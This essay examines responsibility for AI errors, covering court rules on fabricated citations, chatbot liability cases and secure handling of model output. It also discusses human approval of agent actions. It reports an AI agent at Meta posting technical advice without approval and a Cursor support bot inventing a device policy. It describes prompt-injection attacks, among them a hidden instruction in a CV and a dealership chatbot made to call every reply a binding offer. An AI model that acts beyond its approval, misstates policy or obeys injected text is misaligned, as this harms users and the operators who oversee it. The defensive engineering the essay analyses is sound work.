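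Some courts now want a statement that someone has checked. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Other courts have been more hesitant. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it, while the Ninth Circuit required one firm that it had sanctioned to provide certifications for two years.

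Since lawyers are already responsible for what they sign, a rule like Florida's mostly reminds them of that duty when they file. The reminder could help a lawyer who had never heard of invented cases, as Schwartz apparently hadn't, but it would do less for one who signs without reading. LoDuca signed a declaration under penalty of perjury without opening a single case, and Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they know AI tools are unreliable and then file a brief with false citations anyway.

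### The Meta incident

The same view appears inside companies. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted technical advice without approval. An employee followed the advice, which left data exposed inside the company for about two hours. Meta replied that the post was labeled in a footer as coming from a bot, and that further checks would have prevented the harm.

Meta is probably right that a check by the employee would have prevented the error. The employee could have asked a colleague or tested the change, and the decision to act was the last chance to stop the error. But an approval step before the agent posted might also have prevented it, so Meta's point does not show that the employee was the right person to do the check. The footer matters more for blame than for safety. It gave the employee a general reason to doubt the advice, but because such labels appear under both good and bad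 advice, it could not show that this advice was dangerous.

The argument from knowledge also fits the incident less well than it fits a court filing. A lawyer knows that a judge will read the brief, but someone who follows technical instructions may not know that a change will affect who can see the data, and so may not know the stakes.

### When checking costs as much as the work

People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they are less able to notice a wrong one. If they have to do the research themselves to be sure, the chatbot has saved them no time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tools save.

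Defenders of the view can reply that the duty should follow the stakes. The American Bar Association takes roughly this position in its Formal Opinion 512, which Vaquill quotes: how much a lawyer must verify "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the task. A simple version of the idea uses the quantities from the formula for expected loss. If a share p of outputs are wrong, a check catches a share d of those, a missed error costs c and the check itself costs k, then checking is worthwhile when

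p × d × c > k

Suppose 2% of the chatbot's refund answers are wrong, and a wrong answer would lose the customer £120. If reading the returns policy would catch 90% of the errors, reading it is worth £2.16 to her, or about ten minutes of her time at £13 an hour. If she finds the policy confusing and would catch only half of them, reading it is worth £1.20 and will probably take her longer. So a customer who knows less has less reason to check, because she would catch fewer errors and probably spend more time doing it.

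For a lawyer, whether checking is worth the cost depends on what has to be checked. Suppose that filing a bad citation costs $3,000 and that 1% of a tool's citations are fabricated. Looking one up to see whether it exists is worth almost $30 on average and takes a minute or two, so the objection about cost is weak here. Reading a decision to see whether it supports the argument takes much longer. Half an hour at $300 an hour costs $150, which is worthwhile only if more than 5% of the cases fail to support what the brief says about them. The objection is much stronger for that kind of error, although reading the cases is arguably part of a lawyer's job anyway.

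This calculation counts only the checker's own losses, but other people bear many of the losses too. Castel's list of harms in *Mata* included the opponent's time and money, the court's time, and the real arguments that the client might have missed the chance to make. A lawyer who ignores these harms will check too little. Sanctions shift some of the losses back to the lawyer. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Without such pressure, people may not check. Axios cites a March 2026 paper in which the main reason service workers failed to check AI content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

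People who represent themselves in court are the hardest case for the view. They can have as much at stake as any lawyer, but they often lack the training to check an output, and Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that they often can't get a lawyer either. Courts appear to make some allowance for this, though a lighter penalty doesn't repair a case that relies on invented law. In Charlotin's entries for early November 2025, many self-represented people received a warning or no recorded penalty, while one lawyer in Colorado had to pay $28,000 in fines and costs.

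Making outputs easier to check would help more. Free Law Project, which Hicks writes for, offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with real court records. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson consider whether software could do some of this checking for the courts.

Providers also affect how well users can judge what to check. A user may know how much harm an error would do, but the provider is usually better placed to know how often errors occur. Some companies advertised that their legal research tools avoided hallucinations or were free of them. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested leading tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library reports. Tools have improved since then, but a lawyer who believed the advertising at the time would have put the chance of an error near zero and seen little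 to check. Pfefferkorn holds lawyers responsible for every word they file, but also argues that vendors must not oversell their tools or hide their faults. The duty to check is fairer when the provider publishes its error rates than when it promises accuracy in its advertising and disclaims it in its terms.

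## The view that an organisation answers for what its chatbot says

A second view is that the shop is responsible for whatever its chatbot tells the customer with order A17, even though she could read the returns policy before trusting the chatbot. The reason is that the shop wrote the policy and chose to have a chatbot answer questions about it.

The shop can do far more to prevent errors than a customer can. Before launch, it can ask the chatbot a thousand refund questions and check the answers against its own rules, while the customer sees only one answer. The shop also keeps the money it saves on staff, so if customers bear the cost of wrong answers, it gains little by reducing them. And the answers appear under the shop's name, to people who came to its website to deal with it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) defend this kind of accountability in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to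 Blame?*. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports their argument that a company would be liable for errors by human writers, and that they see no reason to excuse it for using software instead.

Long before chatbots, courts held companies to what their computers did. Barry Sookman's Canadian technology law blog cites a 1972 American decision that bound the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal its computer had made. The court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." Philosophers dispute whether a company asserts anything through its machine, but decisions like this don't depend on the answer because they treat software as a tool of whoever uses it.

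### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions at full price and applied for the reduction within a week, but never got it.

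The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. Negligent misrepresentation is a civil wrong, and a victim can claim compensation for it without showing that the other side broke a contract. It has five elements:

| Moffatt had to show that | The tribunal's finding |
|---|---|
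| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted it, and a representative had admitted to "misleading words" |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
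| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal rejected the view that the customer had to check the chatbot's answer, saying the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

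The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The well-known phrase is Rivers's paraphrase. The argument as he reports it was broader, since it would also have excused the airline for what its human staff said. Legislators could in principle create separate entities of this kind. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed corporate personhood for firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026), but Air Canada's chatbot was not a firm.

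Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and this one rested on thin evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, an Air Canada employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. The airline did not explain how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Barry Sookman's blog notes that the airline might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, and that it apparently did not invoke any disclaimer on its website. A company that did both would have a better chance of winning. The blog also cites a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case is a poor guide to how courts will judge reasonable care with a language model, whose answers are harder to predict.

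### Compensation or the promised money

The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages for a false statement and did not decide that Air Canada had promised a refund. Such damages are meant to put victims where they would have been if nobody had misled them, while enforcing a promise would put them where they would have been if the company had kept it. The difference hardly mattered to Moffatt, because the tribunal used the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights.

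The customer with order A17 could be owed much more if the chatbot's statement was a binding commitment than if it was only a misrepresentation. Suppose she expects a £120 refund, buys a replacement for £130, and can resell it for £100. The false statement has cost her £30. If it bound the shop to refund her, the shop owes her £120. If the shop corrects the error before she buys anything, she has lost nothing and has no claim for misrepresentation, but a binding commitment would still entitle her to the £120. To get that money, she has to show that the chatbot's words could commit the shop.

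### Apparent authority

The law on agents, meaning people who act for someone else, offers one way to show this. Suppose the shop lets a clerk approve refunds of up to £50, and the clerk approves one of £120. The shop never gave permission for that, but it put the clerk behind a desk marked "Refunds", and a reasonable customer would conclude that the clerk could decide. The clerk then has apparent authority, and the shop has to pay. The customer's belief must be reasonable and come from the shop's own conduct, so the shop would not have to pay if the customer knew about the £50 limit, or if a stranger in the queue had claimed the authority to approve the refund.

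A shop's chat window may create the same belief, because the shop puts its logo on it, invites customers to ask about refunds, and perhaps gives the chatbot access to their orders. A notice that staff must approve every refund would undermine the belief more than a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, since clerks also make mistakes and can still bind the shop.

The doctrine applies to chatbots only by analogy, because lawyers developed it for agents who are legal persons. If a court instead treats the chatbot as a tool, the chatbot's words are the shop's own. The court then asks what a reasonable customer would think the shop had offered, and often reaches the same result.

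In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by stating that the reply was a legally binding offer. Bakke then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot generated a reply agreeing to the sale. The dealership did not hand over the car, and no court ruled on the matter.

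Bakke would have had a weak case. The chatbot carried the dealership's name, but Bakke had dictated the crucial words, and no reasonable buyer thinks that a dealer sells new cars for a dollar. Contract law generally does not let buyers enforce an offer they know is a mistake. The dealership would have had a harder time avoiding liability if a buyer had asked an ordinary question about the price and the chatbot had offered $2,000 off, because dealers do give such discounts and the buyer would not have told the chatbot what to say.

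In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code, found themselves logged out when they switched between computers. One emailed support and got a reply, signed "Sam", that attributed the logouts to a policy of one device per subscription. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. Some users cancelled their subscriptions before the company apologised and promised to label its AI-written replies.

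A reasonable customer would have taken the answer as Cursor's word, because the question was ordinary and the answer was plausible and came from the company's own support address under a human name. But apparent authority helps customers when an output gives them something, and "Sam" had announced a restriction, which no customer wants to enforce. Someone who had bought a second subscription because of the email could have claimed the cost as a loss from a false statement, the same kind of claim Moffatt made.

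### Whose statement it is

Courts in Germany have gone furthest in attributing a chatbot's false statements to its operator. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic clinic whose directors call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The association had asked the clinic's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. When asked for their exact title, it gave one that does not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the clinic had never claimed on its website that they had.

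The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had chosen its answers. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the clinic's own conduct. After the association complained, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with an instruction to the model and a filter on the German word for "specialist". The judges took this as proof that the clinic controlled the chatbot. They also found that the clinic should have acted before launch, because people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctors are specialists. The court left open whether a company also answers for errors that a user provokes with leading questions, as Bakke did. The clinic can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

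DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents Hamm and *Moffatt* together as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website.

Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied similar reasoning to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", and the resulting overview began with "Yes" and tied the publisher to dubious companies. German law usually makes a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. But the court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it was in Google's words and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Otherwise the publisher might have had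 nobody to sue over those claims.

The Munich decision is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, counts earlier rulings in Frankfurt and Hamburg as part of the same trend. However, on June 1, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a trade mark and competition claim over AI-generated answers. The brand's owner had also argued that the operator controlled the algorithms.

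In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation case against OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely included an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Walters failed on several grounds: Riehl had not believed the output, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he admitted he had suffered no damage.

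A second American case is still open. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused in July 2026 to dismiss a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a white supremacist. The judge has not found Google liable. Starbuck also alleges, citing the chatbot itself, that Google deliberately biased the model against him. According to Claims Journal, the judge called this theory "sensational" but declined to rule out, before any evidence was in, that the chatbot could review its own programming. The chatbot's statements have helped keep this allegation in the case for now, but they are weak evidence because a language model can invent an account of its own construction as easily as a refund rule.

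Some of the difference between these countries comes from what the plaintiffs wanted. The German plaintiffs mainly asked the courts to stop the statements, which did not require proof that the company was at fault. Moffatt and Walters wanted damages, so they had to prove fault. Establishing that a statement is the company's own is only the first step in a claim for damages.

### What disclaimers changed

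The clinic in Hamm argued that its customers knew AI chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. The court replied that there was no evidence that customers generally do this, and that many trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The judges cited no studies for their claim about consumers, but their point about the clinic is hard to rebut.

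Google told the Munich court that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but still held Google responsible. German press law already makes publishers responsible for a headline that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges found that the overview likewise read as a finished answer, with no sign that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

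In *Walters*, disclaimers helped the defendant, OpenAI. The company had repeatedly warned users about errors, and AEI reports that ChatGPT also told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from the period when the suit was filed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Eric Goldman's blog observes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, similar cases will fail. The ruling can also be read more narrowly, as depending on the specific warnings and Riehl's own doubts. On that reading, a claim might still succeed when a reader believes the output and repeats it.

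Who is harmed also matters. The customer with order A17 can at least see a notice in the chat window. Walters and the Munich publisher were not users, so a disclaimer could protect them only by making other people disbelieve what they read.

### Customer-service rules

California has approached the problem by giving customers access to a person. Assembly Bill 1609, which the governor signed on September 28, 2026, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

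The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires these businesses to let customers ask for a human agent during regular business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to schedule an appointment within one business day. They may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably mistake it for a human. This would apply to a bot that signs its emails "Sam", if the company is large enough. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000. Only public prosecutors can bring a case.

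Business groups opposed the bill. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) warned that it would raise costs and might make service worse. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to an earlier version that allowed only five minutes. The final law is more flexible because a business can offer an appointment instead and meet the good-faith test with commercially reasonable measures.

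The law does not require chatbots to be accurate, and it does not change a company's other legal duties. It helps customers who already doubt an answer or cannot get one. Moffatt did not doubt the chatbot, and spoke to an Air Canada representative by phone on the day of the first booking. They discussed the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether a passenger could claim it after the flight.

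### Whether liability discourages useful chatbots

Every language model makes some errors, so a company that has to pay for all of them may decide not to offer one. In *Walters*, the ABA Journal reports, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge answered that OpenAI could not then operate ChatGPT at all without being liable for its mistakes, however much care it took. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI Overviews were right 91% of the time, which at Google's volume still leaves millions of wrong answers an hour.

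The objection is fairly weak for a shop's own chatbot. Suppose the chatbot handles 10,000 refund questions a month and saves the shop £3 on each, or £30,000 in total. If 2% of its answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs a customer £40 on average, the shop could compensate everyone for £8,000 and still save £22,000. If 10% are wrong, customers lose £40,000. A shop that had to compensate them would fix the chatbot or switch it off, while a shop that didn't would keep it running to save the £30,000. In this example, liability discourages the shop from using the chatbot only when its errors cost more than it saves.

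The balance of costs and benefits is less reassuring for a general-purpose system. Its provider receives only a small part of the benefit users get, and cannot test the model on every person and company they might ask about. If the provider had to pay for every false statement, it might block all questions about named people, including the many that the model would have answered correctly.

Courts can limit this effect without excusing the operator altogether. Under a negligence standard, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, though Eric Goldman's blog points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which courts will judge it. The Munich court suggested that an operator could also be required to check a particular statement only after someone complains. In that case, the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form,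 but Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. Google also claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI search impossible, but offered nothing to support this.

A shop needs less of this protection for statements about its own refunds, because it already has the right answer and can use ordinary code to show it to the customer instead of generating it with the model.

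## The view that software must treat model output as untrusted input

Liability gives the shop a reason to prevent wrong refunds, but a programmer still has to write the code to do it. Security engineers have a rule that such code should treat the model's output as if a stranger had typed it into a form on the shop's website.

One reason is that a program doesn't check a model's output unless a programmer has written the check. Without one, a payment program will refund £1,200 on a £120 order if the model outputs that amount. The danger is greater with programs that run text as code. A web browser displays most of a page but runs any scripts in it, a database carries out the queries it receives, and a shell, which administrators use to control a computer, runs each line as a command. If a developer passes a model's text straight to one of these programs, words that the developer only wanted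 to display or store may run as code.

Strangers can also influence what the model generates. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve the application, and the model may follow that sentence as if the recruiter had written it. This attack, known as prompt injection, works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one text and computes the next word from all of it. Developers can make the attack harder, for instance by marking which parts are data, but David C thinks they may never be able to rule it out. So a customer who can write to the shop's chatbot may have some control over every function the chatbot can call.

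### OWASP's category

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the main security risks in applications built on language models. The fifth risk in the 2025 edition, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, is the failure to validate, sanitise or otherwise properly handle model output before passing it to other components. Validating output means testing it against rules, and sanitising it means removing or disarming the dangerous parts.

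The category dates from the first list in 2023, when OWASP's *LLM02* ranked it second as "Insecure Output Handling". OWASP's slides for that list (2023) summarize the main remedy as "Treat LLM output like user input". In the August 2026 edition, the category fell to tenth and last place, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). That ranking was based three-quarters on a practitioner vote and one-quarter on data from 7,714 recorded incidents. The fall does not show that the risk has shrunk, since a ranking only compares risks with each other, and OWASP widened the category in the same edition.

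OWASP separates improper output handling from overreliance, which it defines as depending too much on the accuracy or appropriateness of outputs. Whether an answer about refunds is true doesn't determine whether it is safe for a browser to display, since even a true answer can contain text that the browser runs as a script. The distinction is useful to developers because they can make text safe to display without knowing whether it is true.

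Treating model output as untrusted input works less well for tool calls, where software can act on a false amount. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) explains that the 2026 edition of the list has a separate entry for misinformation, which covers false information that influences an automated workflow as well as a person. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but Invicti reports that it ranked near the top in the incident data. Practitioners may therefore be underestimating errors that a program accepts because they are in a valid format.

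MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has a similar entry, *CWE-1426*, in its catalogue of software weaknesses, but it discourages analysts from filing real flaws there. *CWE-1426* notes that many such flaws look like familiar ones in which the dangerous input happens to come from a model. If so, developers can prevent many of them with methods they already use for input from people.

### Checking the form of a call

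Suppose a customer returns order B42 on time and is due the £120 she paid. The model drops the decimal point from "120.0" and generates this call:

refund(order: "B42", amount: 1200)

The shop's code parses the call and compares it with a schema, which describes the form a valid call must take. The schema requires an order number of one letter and two digits, an amount that is a positive number, and nothing else. The code would reject an amount of "about a hundred", but the call for £1,200 passes. A maximum of £500 in the schema would stop this call but would still allow a £400 refund on the same order.

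Instead of rejecting malformed calls afterwards, a provider can stop the model from generating them. The usual method is constrained decoding, which underlies many of the features that providers call structured output. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token, or small piece of text, that could come next. The surrounding software works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the rest. If P(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and S is the sum of these probabilities over the allowed tokens, the new probability is

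P′(t) = P(t) / S if t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that when the model reaches the amount, it gives 50% to "1200", 30% to "120" and 20% to words that are not numbers, treating each number as one token for simplicity. The constraint removes the words, so S is 80% and the probabilities of the two numbers rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. If generation runs to the end, the output will contain a number in the right place. But the wrong number, "1200", is still more likely than the right one, in the same ratio of five to three, because the schema contains no information about what the customer paid.

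Constrained decoding can hide an error. Without it, a model that had no record of the order might have generated a sentence stating that the record was missing. If the schema allows only an order number at that point, the model has to generate one, and the result looks like any other call. Developers can avoid this by adding an option such as "order not found" to the schema.

### Disarming text for its destination

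A chatbot's answer is free text, so a schema does little to control what it contains. The shop's software should encode the answer before putting it on a web page. In HTML, "<" marks the start of an instruction to the browser. Encoding replaces it with a code that the browser displays as "<" without treating it as an instruction. The right encoding depends on where the text is going, because a character that is harmless on a web page may have a special meaning to a database.

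For databases, the standard defence is a parameterised query. Suppose the shop's code looks up a customer by a surname that the model has extracted from an email. If the code builds the query by pasting in the name, the apostrophe in "O'Brien" can end the name early, and the database reads the remaining letters as part of the command. This can happen by accident, but an attacker can also exploit it. With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database has already fixed the command, so nothing in the name can change it.

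There is good evidence that this works. David C dates the peak of such attacks on databases to around 2010, and notes that they are now rare on websites because years of breaches led developers to adopt better methods. But while parameterised queries protect the database from the model's output, they do not protect the model from the text it reads, and David C sees no equivalent that would. They also help only when a programmer has written the query. If a manager asks which customers returned shoes in May and the model writes the whole query, the command itself is model output. The shop then has to restrict what the query can do, for example by running it from an account that can read the sales data but not change it.

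### Permitted actions and business rules

A well-formed call can still name a function the chatbot should not use or an address it should not contact. The shop can keep a list of permitted functions and destinations and refuse everything else. Destinations matter even when the chatbot only displays text. Some programs automatically load images and links in an output, and the address they contact can include private data, which then reaches whoever runs the site. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* records a 2025 flaw in the messaging product Mattermost, which had not restricted the sites its model could request to contact. A user could use prompt injection to extract data from any server the victim could reach.

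Blocking a list of forbidden content is weaker than accepting only what is known to be good. MITRE's *CWE-20* recommends the second approach because a list of bad inputs will probably miss at least one. The problem is worse with language models because an instruction can be rephrased in endless ways.

Business rules test whether a call makes sense for the organisation. MITRE's example is a program that expects a colour and receives "boat", which is made of ordinary letters but is not a colour. For refunds, the shop's rule could be

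already refunded + requested ≤ price paid

The customer paid £120 for order B42 and the shop has refunded nothing so far, so the code refuses the call to refund £1,200. The rule has to count earlier refunds because a model can generate two calls for £120, each of which would pass on its own. A safer design leaves the amount out of the call and has the code look up the price.

Suppose the model requests a £120 refund on order A17, whose return period ended a week ago. The order number and amount have the right form, and the customer did pay £120, so the call passes both the schema and the rule on amounts. The shop needs another rule that compares the date of the return with the deadline. The software company SAP tells developers to include checks of this kind, such as checking the status of a business object, as well as checks on format.

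The date rule works because the shop's records contain the date. Many shops also refund faulty goods after the normal deadline. Suppose the call has a field for the reason, and the code waives the deadline when that field contains "faulty". Whether a late refund is allowed then depends on what the model wrote in that field, and the model may have taken it from an untrue complaint or made it up.

| Refund call | Schema | Amount rule | Date rule |
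|---|---|---|---|
| £1,200 on B42 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| £120 on A17 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| £120 on A17, reason "faulty" | Passes | Passes | Waived |

To catch the last call, the shop needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an inspection of the returned item. More rules of the same kind will not catch it.

### Limiting the damage

Some bad calls will pass every test, so engineers also limit what those calls can do. Invicti quotes the 2026 list's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

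Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. If the refund function can pay only the card that the customer used for the order, no model output can send the money to anyone else. David C recommends a stricter version that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A customer cannot approve her own refund, so a model should not be able to approve it while processing her messages. It could submit a request on her behalf, which the shop's code would approve or reject. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security company NCC Group, criticises the common design in which a single model can call any function in any context.

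Sandboxing means running a program in an isolated environment. If a model writes code to chart the shop's sales, the shop can run that code in a temporary container that holds a copy of the sales figures and has no internet connection. A mistake can then damage only the copy, though the chart may still be wrong. Sandboxing is less useful for refunds, because a refund has to take effect outside the sandbox.

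Logging lets the shop find out what happened and respond, though it prevents nothing by itself. David C suggests recording tool calls and potentially the model's full input and output. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. The shop could also use the log to count how often its amount rule stops a refund, but not how many bad refunds passed every rule.

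### Whether strict rules defeat the purpose

Developers may object that these rules take away what makes language models worth using. Customers describe their problems in many ways, and some have good claims that no rule anticipated. If the chatbot can only choose from four functions and a fixed list of reasons, a form on the shop's website would work just as well.

Supporters of this view reply that the rules restrict what the output can do but leave the model free to interpret what the customer says. A form makes the customer work out which category her problem belongs to. A model can read a rambling complaint in Polish, identify the order and the problem, and generate the same short call that the form would have produced. The shop can also set different rules for different uses. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre treats drafting text for a person to review as safer than anything that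 runs, queries a database or sends messages automatically.

Cases that no rule anticipated can go to staff. Suppose the shop issues 10,000 refunds a month, each for £120, and 200 of them are wrong. A new rule stops 100 of the wrong refunds and 300 good ones. If staff resolve all 400 correctly at £4 each, the reviews cost £1,600 and the rule prevents £12,000 of losses. If the rule stopped 3,000 good refunds instead of 300, the reviews would cost £12,400, which is more than the losses it prevents.

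This reply is much weaker for agents with open-ended tasks. A user who asks an agent to research and book a holiday cannot list in advance every site it will need, and an agent that loses its privileges whenever it reads a stranger's web page may be unable to finish the booking. Developers can loosen the rules and accept more risk, or have a person approve the important steps. David C adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system's security, a language model may be the wrong tool.

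## The view that consequential actions need approval first

For open-ended tasks such as booking a holiday, an alternative to strict rules is to let the agent work freely but require a person's approval before any consequential step, such as paying for the flights.

One argument for requiring approval is that people know things that no rule anticipates. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to delete every file ending in ".tmp" from a project folder. Such files are usually temporary, but whether they are safe to delete depends on how the user works. A rule can match the file names without identifying which files matter, and a better model might not identify them either, because the user may never have mentioned them.

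The other argument is that some actions cannot be undone. A user can still correct a wrong summary after reading it, but cannot prevent the loss once an agent has bought a non-refundable ticket or emailed a client.

Wang and colleagues also found that, of the 21 agent products they examined up to April 2026, 15 paused for approval while running, and none relied entirely on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's wishes. They treat this as large-scale validation, but it is fairly weak evidence, since companies may use approval because it is easy to build or because it leaves the user responsible for the result. Anthropic and OpenAI also now offer coding agents in which a model can approve actions in the user's place.

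### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

EU law contains a weaker form of this view. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system safely.

This duty mostly requires that people be able to intervene, and it does not generally require them to approve actions first. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

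The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amended Act postpones them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A holiday-booking agent or a shop's refund system fits none of those fields, so the article probably won't cover it.

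The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises them to audit regularly whether that approval still works.

### What the approver sees

The simplest design is a permission prompt for each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval by default before every file write and every command. The approver usually sees the command, which a programmer can often judge but most other people cannot. Some products show little more than an allow-or-deny question. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Many products therefore offer an "always allow" button, but each click adds to what the agent can do without approval,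 and users rarely revoke those permissions.

Plan approval shows the person all the intended steps at once, such as finding flights under £200, booking a hotel near the beach and adding both to the calendar. A plan is easier to judge than thirty separate commands, but it leaves out details, and an agent often can't make a sensible one until it has gathered some information. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests approving a limited exploration first and the plan afterwards. One approval can then cover several tool calls within its limits, but the agent has to ask again if the cheapest flight costs £260.

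A user can also set standing rules in advance on a settings page, and may then never see the action itself. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because the agent's own configuration is stored there and changing it could alter the agent's permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the software first block forbidden actions, then run those it recognises as low-risk, and refer everything else to a person. The shop's rules for refund calls are similar, except that they block unlisted actions instead of referring them to a person.

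In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier takes over most of the approval decisions. It checks each tool call before it runs for dangers such as mass deletion of files or leaks of sensitive data. It allows calls it rates as safe and blocks those it rates as risky, and the agent then has to try something else. The user gets a prompt only if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, so the few requests that reach a person are not necessarily the ones with the highest stakes. Human judgement was supposed to help most when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks context about the user's systems, and Anthropic warns that the classifier may allow risky actions in those cases.

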